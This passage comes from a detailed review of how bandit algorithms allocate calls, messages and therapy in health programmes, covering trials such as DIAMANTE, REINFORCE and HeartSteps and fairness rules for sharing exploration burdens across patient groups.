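The evidence that SAHELI's calls increase listening is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they improve health. The health study also had no group in which a simpler method chose whom to call, so even a real improvement could have come from the calls themselves rather than from the algorithm's choices.

A call uses a health worker's time, whereas an automated message costs very little, so a programme can experiment more freely with messages. *Learning to Call* (2025) reports a field trial of a bandit for delivering messages in a maternal health programme, rather than for deciding whom to call.

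### Keheala: one service, two kinds of evidence

Keheala runs a phone service in Kenya for people with tuberculosis, who have to take medication for months. Patients confirm each day that they have taken it. If a patient hasn't confirmed for 48 hours, a support worker may send a message or call. *Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (Baek, Boutilier and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies of real patients in which the service improved adherence and health outcomes. In those studies, Keheala used the fixed 48-hour rule and no learning algorithm.

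On an average day, the workers could reach only about one in eight of the patients who were eligible for a call. Baek and colleagues asked whether they could use data from one of the trials to prioritise patients better. Their method, DecompPI, predicts how often each patient will confirm in future with and without a call today, assuming that the old rule applies from tomorrow. It then chooses the patients with the largest difference between the two predictions. The method learns only from past data and doesn't experiment.

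They tested it in a simulation based on patients from the trial whose data they had not used to train the method.

| Rule | Calls a day | Simulated share of days confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | 0 | 54.2% |
| Keheala's 48-hour rule | 26 | 62.0% |
| DecompPI | 12 | 62.2% |
| DecompPI | 26 | about 65% |

The simulation suggests that Keheala could get the same result with fewer than half the calls. No patient in the study received calls chosen by the new method, and the outcome was whether patients confirmed taking their medication, not whether they were cured.

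The team also simulated a contextual bandit that used Thompson sampling and kept learning during the programme. It saved only about three of the 26 daily calls, and with the smallest budgets it did worse than the 48-hour rule. It made too few calls to collect enough data on their effects. It chose patients based only on whether a call would make them confirm the next day, so it often chose those who were fairly likely to confirm anyway.

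With 26 calls a day, DecompPI reduced the number of patients who confirmed on fewer than 10% of days by 28 out of 3,594, compared with the 48-hour rule. The bandit increased that number, even though it raised the overall average.

Keheala's original rule didn't rank the eligible patients, so who got a call was largely a matter of chance. This provided the comparisons that DecompPI later needed. But the trial had almost no information on what happens when a worker calls someone who confirmed the day before, so Baek and colleagues restricted every simulated policy to patients who had been silent for at least two days. As a result, neither the old data nor the new policy could show whether an earlier call would prevent some patients from stopping.

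### Equal rates, proportional rates and the worst-off group

A programme that wants to share its calls more fairly must first decide what to equalize. Suppose it has 800 patients in one language group and 200 in another. Without calls, patients in the larger group would listen to messages in an average of 10 of the next 20 weeks, and patients in the smaller group in an average of 6. A call adds 1.5 weeks in the larger group but only 1 week in the smaller group, perhaps because few health workers speak the smaller group's language well. The programme can make 200 calls, at most one per patient.

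| Rule | Calls to larger group | Calls to smaller group | Weeks gained in total | Average weeks, larger group | Average weeks, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 200 | 0 | 300 | 10.38 | 6.00 |
| Equal call rates | 160 | 40 | 280 | 10.30 | 6.20 |
| Rates proportional to weeks missed | 148 | 52 | 274 | 10.28 | 6.26 |
| Worst-off group first | 0 | 200 | 200 | 10.00 | 7.00 |

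Equal call rates reduce the total gain by only 7%, but the gap between the groups still grows, from 4 weeks to 4.1, because each call helps the smaller group less. Rates proportional to need keep the gap almost constant. Only the last rule narrows it, but that rule reduces the total gain by a third and leaves the larger group with no calls. If the smaller group benefits less because of the language problem, hiring workers who speak its language could help it more than any of these rules.

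Several methods guarantee patients a minimum amount of attention. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProbFair, which gives every patient some chance of being chosen at each step. They tested it on a model of patients who use breathing machines at night, and report that it preserved the total benefit. *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) also constrains the choice of arms so that different people and communities are fairly represented. A guaranteed chance of a call also produces data on people whom the programme would otherwise never call, as a minimum assignment probability does in an app.

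Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, argue that equal attention doesn't ensure balanced outcomes. In their example, a diabetes programme has only a few glucose monitors. Some patients respond quickly to a monitor, others need one for about twice as long, and a third group improves without one. Giving monitors to every group at the same rate wastes some on the third group, while maximizing total reward neglects the second. The researchers also criticize a rule that chooses patients in proportion to their expected reward, since it ignores whether a patient needs help to do well.

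They propose two objectives based on outcomes. *Maximin* makes the worst-off group's result as good as possible. *Nash welfare* maximizes the product of the groups' results, so a gain counts for more in a group with a low result. In one of their numerical examples, two groups start with results of 1 and 4, and a planner has two units of a resource. Each unit adds 2 to the first group's result or 4 to the second's. To maximize the total, the planner gives both units to the second group, for results of 1 and 12. Under Nash welfare, the planner gives one unit to each group, for 3 and 8. Under maximin, the planner gives both to the first group, for 5 and 4. The total gain is 8 in the first case, 6 under Nash welfare and 4 under maximin. The price of fairness is the share of the largest gain that is given up, which is 25% for Nash welfare and 50% for maximin.

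Nash welfare favours small groups. One extra call raises a small group's total by a larger percentage than a big group's, so small groups get more calls per person even if their members are no worse off. Killian and colleagues correct this by calculating the allocation as if all groups were the same size and then scaling the result to their actual sizes.

Killian, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes*, applied both objectives to a simulated programme for type 2 diabetes. The programme could contact a tenth of its patients each month. The simulation recorded whether each patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, was below 8 after a year. Patients were divided into six groups by sex and three age ranges.

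All the restless bandits got up to 10% more patients to the target than simple rules that contacted people with high blood sugar. The maximin bandit reduced inequality between the groups to nearly a quarter of its level under the bandit that maximized the total, with only slightly fewer patients reaching the target. But getting 200 of 300 patients to the target took about 45 contacts a month with maximin, compared with about 30 with either the bandit that maximized the total or the Nash version, and up to 100 with the simple rules.

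In another simulation, contacts barely helped one of the groups. Maximin kept spending resources on that group because it remained the worst off, and everyone else did worse as a result. Nash welfare achieved about as good a total as the bandit that maximized the total, and shared the results more equally. The better objective therefore depends on whether calls can help the worst-off group, and a programme that has rarely called that group's members may not know whether they can.

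The simulation avoided this problem by giving the planner the chances of each change of state in advance. Killian and colleagues took some of these chances from data on insurance claims and dropout, but assumed much of the effect of contacting patients. For example, they assumed that responding to a contact raised a patient's monthly chance of reaching the target by 25% in the youngest age range and 75% in the oldest. Their assumptions therefore created part of the inequality that their methods reduced. The claims data covered only people with private insurance in the United States. Killian and colleagues suggest that later work should include race, ethnicity and location, and test the method in a real programme.

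## What trials of adaptive messages and therapy found for different patients

Researchers have tested several learning systems on real patients, including some from groups that digital health studies often leave out. The results can bear on three separate claims about equity. A trial can show that a system worked in an underserved population only if it compares people from that population who used the system with similar people who didn't. Researchers must compare the size of the benefit between groups to show that the system worked equally well for them. They also need records of how often patients in each group received options the system was still testing to show that the groups shared exploration equally.

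One of these claims can be true of a system when another is not. For example, Spanish and English speakers might both end a trial walking 500 more steps a day, even though the program found useful messages for English speakers within two weeks and tried useless ones on Spanish speakers for three months.

### DIAMANTE: walking messages in English and Spanish

DIAMANTE used text messages to encourage people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues analysed 168 participants in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Of these, 63 came from San Francisco's public clinics, where most patients have Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The other 105 joined through online advertisements, which the team added when the pandemic interrupted recruitment in the clinics. Forty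 participants preferred Spanish, 64 were Latinx or Hispanic, and 27 were Black.

For 24 weeks, the control group got only a weekly question about mood. The random and adaptive groups also got daily messages from a shared library. Each day had five options for feedback on the person's steps (including no feedback), four for motivation (including no message) and four time slots, for a total of 80 combinations. In the adaptive group, a contextual bandit chose among them by Thompson sampling, starting with a random message for each person. It used earlier steps and messages, as well as facts such as age, gender and depression score.

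The table follows from the trial's statistical model, which fits a straight line to each group's daily steps.

| Group | Steps a day at the start | Steps a day after 168 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3,480 | 3,616 | 136 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 3,757 | 59 |
| Adaptive messages | 3,197 | 3,803 | 606 |

The adaptive group's increase was about 550 steps larger than the random group's (95% interval 270 to 830) and about 470 larger than the control group's (190 to 750). But the adaptive group started lowest, averaging 2,277 steps on the first day, compared with 3,471 in the random group and 3,701 in the control group. It finished only about 50 steps ahead of the random group. Some of its increase may be a return to normal after a low start, although the differences between the modelled starting levels were not significant.

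The intervals are probably also too narrow, because the model includes a different starting level for each person but only one trend for each group. But some people's daily steps rise over six months and others' fall, whatever messages they get. If these personal changes had a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, they alone would give the comparison with random messages a margin of error of about 560 steps, slightly more than the difference itself.

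Personalization may explain only part of the adaptive group's advantage, because that group also received about 18% more messages. It got no feedback on 6.0% of days and no motivational message on 9.3%, compared with 19.5% and 24.3% in the random group. The program apparently learned that sending something was usually better than sending nothing, so a fixed rule of always sending both messages might have achieved some of the benefit.

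Aguilera and colleagues had planned one subgroup comparison, by place of recruitment. Among clinic patients, the adaptive group's daily steps rose by about 1,000 (31%) over the trial, significantly faster than in either of the other groups. Among online recruits, they rose by about 390 (12%), which was not significantly faster than in the other groups. They write in their abstract that the significant trend persisted in both samples. The adaptive group's steps did increase significantly in both, but they rose significantly faster than the other groups' steps only among clinic patients.

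The clinic result is good news about an underserved population, though it comes from only about 21 people in each group. It also suggests that the system did not favour the better-off participants. But the article does not test whether the effect differed between clinic patients and online recruits, and it reports no results by language, race, sex or education. The team randomized English and Spanish speakers separately to keep the groups balanced, which put 13 Spanish speakers in the adaptive group and 12 in the random group. Under the same assumption about personal changes, comparing those 13 people with those 12 would give a margin of error of about 1,200 steps, more than twice the effect in the whole trial.

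The published figures give the share of each message type for the adaptive group as a whole, so they don't show whether Spanish speakers spent longer receiving messages whose effects were still uncertain.

### REINFORCE: messages about diabetes medication

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, studied 60 patients with type 2 diabetes at a large Massachusetts hospital. All had HbA1c levels of at least 7.5%, above the usual target. Participants needed a smartphone and a working knowledge of English, so the trial couldn't test the system on patients who speak no English. About 58% were White and 43% were women.

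All 60 patients got electronic pill bottles that recorded the time of each opening. For six months, 29 of them also got a daily text message, and the other 31 got no texts except technical reminders. A commercial contextual bandit, Microsoft Personalizer, chose which of five elements to include in each message, such as a mention of loved ones or the number of days in the past week the patient had taken the pills. Its reward was the share of the day's doses the patient took. The program used patients' age, sex, race, education and employment, among other facts, to predict which elements would work. The article doesn't give an exploration rate.

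Patients who got messages took their medication 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.7% in the control group. This difference of 6.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 15 points. After adjusting for imbalances between the groups, such as in education and number of drugs, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimate an effect of 13.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1, p = 0.047). The lower limit of 1.7 seems too high, since the p-value and the upper limit both imply a value close to zero.

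Lauffenburger and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points between patients, but it was about 30. With that much variation, a trial of 60 patients has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true ten-point difference. The trial also can't show whether learning helped, because the control group got no messages. The researchers left out a group with generic messages partly to test the largest effect the system might have.

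They then compared the effect between subgroups defined by eight characteristics, including age, sex and race. The clearest difference was by HbA1c. In patients with HbA1c below 9%, the messages raised adherence by 33.6 points according to the article's main text (36.6 in its abstract). In patients at 9% or above, the effect was not significant. If the overall effect of 13.6 points is an average of the two subgroup effects, the messages would have had to lower adherence by about 13 points in the second group. A reversal that large is hard to explain, so chance probably exaggerated the contrast.

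Among the 29 patients in the trial who got messages, the 17 White patients "responded better" than the 12 others to most or almost all of the message elements. However, Lauffenburger and colleagues measured response by whether patients took all their doses on the day after a message with that element. A group that takes its pills more regularly, with or without messages, would therefore appear more responsive. The groups were also small, and the analysis treated repeated days from the same person as if they came from different people. The result is a reason to look for unequal benefits in a larger trial, but it does not establish that White patients benefited more.

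Lauffenburger and colleagues also report that the message elements explained a growing share of the variation in daily adherence, eventually more than 40%. They interpret this as a sign that the program had learned to send more effective messages. But the elements could explain that variation without affecting adherence if the program tended to send certain ones to patients who already took their pills reliably. Some of the daily figures may also come from as few as five patients.

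### HeartSteps: learning or luck?

A learning program can produce convincing patterns by chance. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such patterns and applied it to a HeartSteps trial with 91 users who had moderately raised blood pressure. The program decided five times a day whether to suggest a walk. For the first week of suggestions, the probability of sending one was fixed at 25%. After that, a separate Thompson sampler for each user, with a prior from an earlier study, set the probability between 20% and 80%. The reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes.

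As in the later Oralytics analysis, the researchers compared the real trial with 500 simulated ones in which suggestions had no effect. Each simulated user kept the real user's situations and the unexplained variation in their steps. The researchers counted a user's treatment as apparently personalized if the program predicted that a suggestion would help on at least 90% or at most 10% of days.

Ghosh and colleagues examined 63 users after excluding those with too little usable data. Treatment appeared to be personalized for 18 of them. However, suggestions had no effect in any of the simulated trials, and about 20% of those trials still produced a more extreme number. Each night's forecast builds on all the earlier data, so a few lucky or unlucky days at the start can keep it on the same side of zero for weeks.

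The direction of the forecasts gave stronger evidence. The program had consistently favoured sending suggestions to 17 of the 18 users, a higher number than in any of the 500 simulated trials. For 13 of the 18, a pattern that extreme was also unlikely to arise by chance in simulations of the same user, but the patterns for the other five could easily have been luck.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether the program had learned to treat people differently in different situations. The designers had expected three factors to matter. For 39 of 60 users, the program's forecasts consistently depended on how much their recent walking at that time of day had varied, and for 7 of 12 users, on whether the person was at home or work. Both numbers were higher than in any simulated trial. The third factor, how much the person used the app, appeared to matter for 4 of 43 users, fewer than the simulations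 produced by chance.

This test shows whether a pattern is too strong to come from the program's random choices. It doesn't show that users walked more than they would have with a simpler program, because everyone in the trial had the same kind of learning system. It also gives no results by sex, age or race. The 28 users the team left out are a concern for equity, because the program learns least about people with few usable decision times. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, an analysis of the later HeartSteps II trial, was even more selective, using ten participants chosen partly because less than 40% of their data were missing.

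In HeartSteps, each user had a separate program, so nobody's exploration served another user in the same trial. Limits on the probabilities guaranteed everyone at least a 20% chance of each option, but the amount of exploration could vary above this minimum. Suppose the program forecasts the same benefit from suggestions for two users, but the forecast is one standard error above zero for one user and only half a standard error above zero for the other, whose routine is irregular. Thompson sampling then gives the regular user a suggestion 84% of the time, which the limit reduces to 80%, and the irregular user 69% of the time. The irregular user therefore gets the less promising option on 31% of occasions instead of 20%. If irregular routines are more common among shift workers, for example, that group will do more of the exploring even though the same rule applies to everyone.

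The rule can also reduce treatment for people who respond weakly. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes how HeartSteps II sends fewer suggestions to participants who stop responding, to give them a break. This helps if they are tired of suggestions, but is less useful if the suggestions never suited their neighbourhood or working hours.

### Therapy for chronic pain

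A program can also decide how much of a therapist's time each patient gets. John Piette and colleagues tested this with 278 American veterans who had chronic back pain, according to the trial's abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News. All were offered ten weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change how they think about and respond to pain. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist every week. In the other group, patients reported their steps and symptoms in daily automated calls. A learning program used these reports to recommend a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session or a recorded message from the therapist for the following week.

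The trial mainly tested whether adaptive therapy was at least about as good as standard therapy. The researchers measured disability on a scale from 0 to 24, where lower is better. After three months, the adaptive group scored 0.72 points lower on average (95% interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher), which met the trial's criterion. After six months, 37% of the adaptive group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard group. The adaptive programme used less than half as much therapist time, and 82% of its patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the standard programme.

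The trial compared two complete programmes, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the algorithm's learning. Short sessions and recorded messages may have helped because they were easier to fit into a week. A comparison with a fixed schedule of shorter sessions would have tested the algorithm better.

The trial also isn't strong evidence about groups that are rare in the veterans' health system. Of the participants, 89% were men and 82% were White. The abstract has no outcomes by sex or race. There were about 21 women in the adaptive group and 9 in the comparison group, so the difference between the two groups of women in improvement rates would have a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. The trial could easily miss a benefit for women as large as the overall one.

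### The gender gap in the pain algorithm

Gajane, Newman and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain*, used the trial's data to ask whether the information a program receives affects men and women differently. They measured the average reward of simulated men and women under LinUCB, the upper-confidence-bound rule from the two-bridge example. They did not compare the health of the actual men and women in the trial. The reward combined the change in a patient's steps with two answers about how much pain interfered with life, minus a small penalty for therapist time.

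The trial's data included outcomes only for the therapy option each patient received, so Gajane and colleagues estimated a formula for each option that calculates a patient's expected reward from their answers. They then generated 50,000 patient interactions, 12.5% of them with women, and repeated the simulation 100 times.

| Information the program used | Average reward, men | Average reward, women |
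|---|---|---|
| All eight facts | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| All except the two answers about pain interference | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| All except progress towards the step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| All except sleep quality and duration | 0.455 | 0.458 |

Women did slightly better than men when the program used all eight facts, but worse than men when it lacked the answers about either pain interference or step goals. Without the pain answers, women's average reward fell by 0.041 and men's by 0.012. Dropping the sleep data instead gave both sexes their highest reward in the table and left no significant gap between them, so more information about patients did not always help.

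The choice of information changed the gap, but Gajane and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the data or the algorithm. In their simulation, each therapy option had one formula, apparently shared by both sexes, so a man and a woman who gave the same answers would respond to treatment in the same way. The simulated gap could therefore come from differences in men's and women's typical answers, but not from a therapy working differently for women with the same symptoms as men.

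The gaps in reward are also small. The largest in the table is 0.018, about 4% of the average reward. A better measure of the algorithm's mistakes is how often it chose an option that was not the best for the patient. Across the six sets of information that Gajane and colleagues report in detail, this happened to women at most 0.9 percentage points more often than to men. Over ten weekly sessions, that is at most about one extra such choice for every 11 women. The researchers acknowledge that the clinical importance of the gaps in reward is unclear.

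Most p-values were below 0.05, so the gaps were unlikely to be noise between simulation runs. More runs would make even a tiny gap significant without adding any information about real women. The trial's adaptive group included about 21 women, who could have supplied at most about 210 weekly sessions. The simulation turned these into about 6,250 interactions per run.

To correct the gap, Gajane and colleagues propose a program in which, for each interaction, a Thompson sampler picks a set of facts and LinUCB uses those facts to pick a therapy option. The researchers scored each set by giving equal weight to a high average reward and a small gap between the sexes. In the simulations, the program learned to use the best set, and it did so sooner if it started with realistic estimates of the rewards.

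No patient in the study received therapy from this corrected program, which learned slowly. With the more realistic starting expectations, it used the best set in only about 39% of the first 5,000 interactions. The actual trial had 168 patients in its adaptive group, who could have at most 1,680 weekly sessions in total, so most patients in a trial of that size would have finished treatment before the correction took effect.

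In a talk about the work, *RL-Driven Pain Care Recommendations*, Gajane (2024) reported that almost all of the 22 combinations of facts the team tried produced gender gaps. Because the best combination was picked from so many, its advantage could shrink with new patients. The slides mention race as another possible source of disparities but give results only for gender.

Gajane and colleagues also tested LinUCB at ten levels of exploration and found no discernible difference in gender fairness. This doesn't settle whether men and women shared the exploration equally, because fairness was averaged over 50,000 interactions and most exploration takes place early. If women bore more of the exploration in the first thousand interactions, which are the ones that matter in a trial, the average could barely change.

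### Which trials bear on which claim

The four systems provide quite different evidence on the three claims.

| System | Worked in an underserved population | Worked equally well across groups | Shared exploration equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMANTE | Some evidence, from 63 public-clinic patients | Larger increase in clinic patients, but no test of the difference | No figures by group |
| REINFORCE | No separate trial in such a population | Exploratory comparisons among 60 patients | No figures by group |
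| HeartSteps | No evidence from the resampling test | No results by demographic group | Same minimum for every user, but no figures by group |
| Chronic pain therapy | Few women or non-White patients | Men and women compared only in simulation | No separate measure of each sex's exploration |

Equal benefit is the hardest of these claims to test, because it requires a precise estimate of the effect in every group. Exploration is easier to describe, because a program that records its forecasts and probabilities can show how often it gave each patient something other than the option it predicted would work best. DIAMANTE's adaptive group included 13 Spanish speakers, with about 2,200 days of treatment in total. Counting the exploratory choices on those days would show exactly how often these patients received them, even though 13 people are far too few to measure an effect. Estimating how much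 worse these patients did because of those choices would still require reliable estimates of outcomes under the alternatives.

A larger trial does not necessarily provide more evidence about groups. Lee and colleagues report that people's earlier step patterns, weight and age had the most influence in PEARL's program. Different kinds of people may well have received different messages as a result, but the article doesn't break the messages down by any of these factors.

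A planned Australian trial may allow a better comparison between men and women. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that uses a contextual bandit to choose exercise messages and when to send them, and that also offers goal setting and a chatbot. The researchers plan to recruit 198 inactive adults through Facebook, spending more on advertisements aimed at men, who respond to them less often. Participants who get the app will also get a free activity tracker. The trial is open only to full-time office workers who speak and read English, so it can't show whether the app works for people in other jobs or without those language skills.

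MoveMentor's program will also have done some of its exploring before the trial begins. Vandelanotte and colleagues report that 300 testers used the app over six months to help train it. Trial participants may therefore receive fewer useless messages at the start, because the testers received them first. A full account of who bore the burden of exploration would have to include those testers and show whether they resembled the people who later benefit.

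## Rules for sharing exploration between groups, and what they cost

A complete record of who received the uncertain options would not establish who should have received them. In the example of two groups that share an inferior treatment, group A does all the exploring under the policy with the lowest total regret. Researchers have proposed several rules that divide the burden differently. These rules differ in what they equalize, and most of them reduce either the total benefit or the evidence collected.

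### Bargaining over the benefits of shared data

Baek and Farias treat the groups as if they were negotiating. If the negotiation failed, each group would learn only from its own patients. A group's gain from sharing is therefore its regret when it learns alone minus its regret under the shared program. The Nash bargaining rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the policy that maximizes

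ln(gain of group A) + ln(gain of group B) + … and so on for every group

The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so a policy that leaves any group with no gain gets the worst possible score. Moving some of the burden from one group to another improves the score if it raises one group's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's.

Nash proved in 1950 that only this rule satisfies four conditions. No other feasible outcome may be better for one group without being worse for another. Groups in identical positions must get identical gains. The choice must not depend on the units or the zero point used to measure a group's outcomes. Removing an option the rule would not have chosen must not change the choice. Not everyone accepts all four conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule in 1975 that replaces the last one.

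In the example, the shared treatment is 0.5 worse than group A's best option and 0.7 worse than group B's. Ruling it out for both groups takes 8 ln T tries. If group B supplies a share x of them, the gains in multiples of ln T are

gain of A = 4x

gain of B = 2.86 − 5.6x

The sum of the logarithms is highest when x is about 0.26. The table compares this choice with the one that minimizes total regret and the one that minimizes the largest group regret.

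| Rule | Share of tries from group B | Regret of group A | Regret of group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 26% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 42% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

In this example, the Nash rule gives each group exactly half of the most it could gain without making the other group worse off than it would be on its own. Group A still does most of the exploring, but it now benefits from group B's presence.

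Under the condition about units, the rule divides the tries in the same way however small group A is, because dividing a group's gain by its number of patients only changes the units. If group A has 500 of 10,000 patients, the long-run formula assigns it about 55 of 74 tries, or 11% of its members, and assigns group B the other 19, or 0.2% of its members. The rule balances interests between whole groups, so a small group can carry a much heavier burden per person.

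Other researchers apply Nash's idea to individual patients. They score a program by the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards, which is low if some patients do very badly. Two patients with success chances of 80% and 20% have a geometric mean of 40%, while two with chances of 50% have one of 50%. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) proves that a program can come close to the best possible score by trying all arms equally at first and then using a standard upper-confidence-bound rule. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) covers a wider family of averages, with a parameter that sets how much weight the worst-off patients get. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) places the Nash version between maximizing the total and aiming for equality. But the geometric mean doesn't depend on which group each patient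 belongs to, so a program can score well even if the patients who do worst all come from one group.

### How PF-UCB follows the bargain

The Nash rule needs the true averages, which a program doesn't know when it starts. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (for "proportionally fair"), estimates them as it goes. It takes these steps for each new patient:

1. From the results so far, it estimates how many tries each inferior treatment needs and how much each group loses per try. It then calculates what share of those tries each group should supply under the Nash rule.
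2. It gives every treatment an upper-confidence-bound score and lists the treatment with the highest score for each group.
3. If the patient can have a listed treatment, and the patient's group has supplied no more than its target share of that treatment's tries, the patient gets it.
4. Otherwise, the patient gets the available treatment with the highest average so far.

Suppose the two unshared treatments have known averages of 0.5 and 0.7. The shared treatment goes on the list whenever its score is above 0.5, because it then has the highest score for group A. When it is on the list and group B has supplied less than 26% of the tries, group B's next patient gets it, even if its score is below 0.7. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would not give it to that patient at a score below 0.7.

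Most of group B's exploring therefore happens after the program has enough evidence to rule the treatment out for group B. Those patients receive it because group A still needs the evidence. Group B as a whole benefits, since it supplies only half as many tries as it would need alone. But the patient who gets the inferior treatment is not the one who benefits, and a doctor who owes each patient the best available care could reasonably object.

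Baek and Farias proved that PF-UCB achieves the highest possible Nash score in the long run. In their simulations of 3,000 patients, its total regret was 4.7% higher than the ordinary rule's, less than the 10% increase that the long-run formulas give.

### The price of fairness

In the two-group example, sharing data can reduce total regret by at most 2.86. The Nash rule reduces it by 2.45, so its price of fairness, the share of the possible reduction it gives up, is 14%.

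Baek and Farias proved an upper limit for G groups:

price of fairness ≤ 1 − r × (2√G − 1) / G

Here r is the smallest of the groups' maximum gains divided by the largest, where a group's maximum gain is the most it could gain without leaving any group worse off than it would be alone. If the maximum gains are equal, r is 1 and the limit is 25% for four groups and 44% for nine. If the largest is twice the smallest, the limit for four groups rises to 63%. In the two-group example, the limit is 35%, more than twice the actual price. A different theorem limits the price to 50% if every treatment is available either to all groups or to only one.

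To find the typical price, Baek and Farias calculated it for 500 random cases in each of several settings. In one type of case, each of ten treatments had a 50% chance of being available to each group. In the other, one group could receive every treatment, and each of the other groups shared a different inferior treatment with it.

| Number of groups | Median price, random availability | Median price, one group with access to everything |
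|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 5.4% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 45.4% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 52.1% |

Sharing exploration fairly adds little to the total burden when many groups have randomly overlapping treatment options, because there are usually several ways to divide the exploration with about the same total burden. It adds much more when a single group would otherwise learn everything from the others' exploration. The second pattern may be closer to medicine, where some patients can take almost any drug and others have few options.

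### Warfarin doses by race and age

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can cause serious harm. Baek and Farias applied their rule to a public dataset on 5,700 patients from nine countries, for whom doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They sorted the doses into low, medium and high, and for each level fitted a formula that predicted from a patient's characteristics whether it was the right one. Assuming these formulas were correct, they calculated each group's long-run regret. The table gives the results in multiples of ln T.

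| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 or over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Both age groups | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

When the program minimizes total regret, race C gains little from sharing data, while race B avoids nearly all the regret it would have alone. The Nash rule reduces race C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1%. Most of the burden moves to race B, whose regret more than quadruples but is still a third of what it would be alone. The rule also frees race A from exploration altogether, even though race A already had the least regret, because its possible gain is so small that each unit of regret avoided is a large percentage of that gain.

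The price of fairness is 0.8% for race. For age, it is 5.7% based on the figures in the article's table, although the article reports 6.1%. According to the article's text, the rule helps race B and the older patients, but the table shows that it helps race C and the younger patients.

These results were calculated for a hypothetical program. No algorithm chose any patient's dose, and the formulas assume that the program runs for a very long time. The lowest total regret should be the same no matter how researchers group the same patients, but it is 78.6 in the analysis by race and 174.8 in the analysis by age, so the two analyses apparently used different models. The article doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't identify the three races, so readers can't judge whether race C is a group that medicine already serves badly.

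Baek and Farias also limit fairness to how their rule divides the burden that exists only because the program doesn't yet know which treatment works. The rule doesn't address other possible unfairness, such as one group being unable to get the best drug, that would remain even after the program had learned everything.

### Making the largest group regret as small as possible

Blanchard and Goyal use a simpler standard, the regret of the group that loses most. In the two-group example, this rule gives both groups a regret of 2.3. The price of fairness is 23%, compared with 14% under the Nash rule.

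Blanchard and Goyal's algorithm, Col-UCB, begins by trying every treatment a set number of times. It then keeps a list of the treatments that could still be the best for some group. In each round, it divides exploration between the groups to give the least-tried treatments on the list as many tries as possible, while keeping every group's estimated loss below a common limit. Groups that would lose a lot from a treatment try it less often. The limit falls as evidence accumulates. Blanchard and Goyal proved that for any pattern of shared treatments, the algorithm's worst-case result is within a factor of roughly (ln T)² of the best possible.

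The proof uses very large constants, which the researchers did not try to reduce. With three treatments and two groups of 10,000 patients each, the algorithm as written would have to try each treatment about 9,900 times before it started to adapt. That is nearly 30,000 tries, more than the 20,000 patients available. The article reports no experiments, so Col-UCB is currently a theoretical result about what is possible, not a method a clinic could use.

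The equal-regret rule also ignores how each group would do alone, so it can leave a group worse off than if it hadn't shared. Suppose group B's best treatment averages 1.0 instead of 0.7. Alone, group B would have a regret of 2.0, because such a large difference is easy to detect. The rule gives both groups a regret of 2.7, so group B would do better to leave. Under the Nash rule, no group does worse than it would alone. Someone who prioritizes the group that loses most might still prefer equal regret, particularly if group B's advantage is undeserved.

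### Guaranteeing exposure and evidence

Designers can instead control the assignment probabilities directly, without estimating anyone's regret. *Fair Adaptive Experiments* (Wei, Ma and Wang, 2023) starts from the problem that designs aiming for precise estimates assign more patients to whichever treatment has the more variable outcomes. If a group's outcomes vary three times as much on a new drug as on the standard one, 75% of the group gets the new drug, even if it harms them. In a group whose outcomes vary equally on both drugs, only 50% get it.

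Wei and colleagues add two restrictions. The probability of getting the new drug may differ between groups by no more than a fixed amount, and at least half of each group must get the treatment that appears better for that group. They tested the design in simulations and on synthetic data.

The two restrictions can conflict. If the new drug helps one group and harms another, a ten-percentage-point limit on the difference between groups would allow, for example, 55% of the first group and 45% of the second to get it. Only 55% of each group would then get the treatment that suits them. Equal exposure to a drug can differ greatly from equal exposure to the better drug when groups respond in opposite ways.

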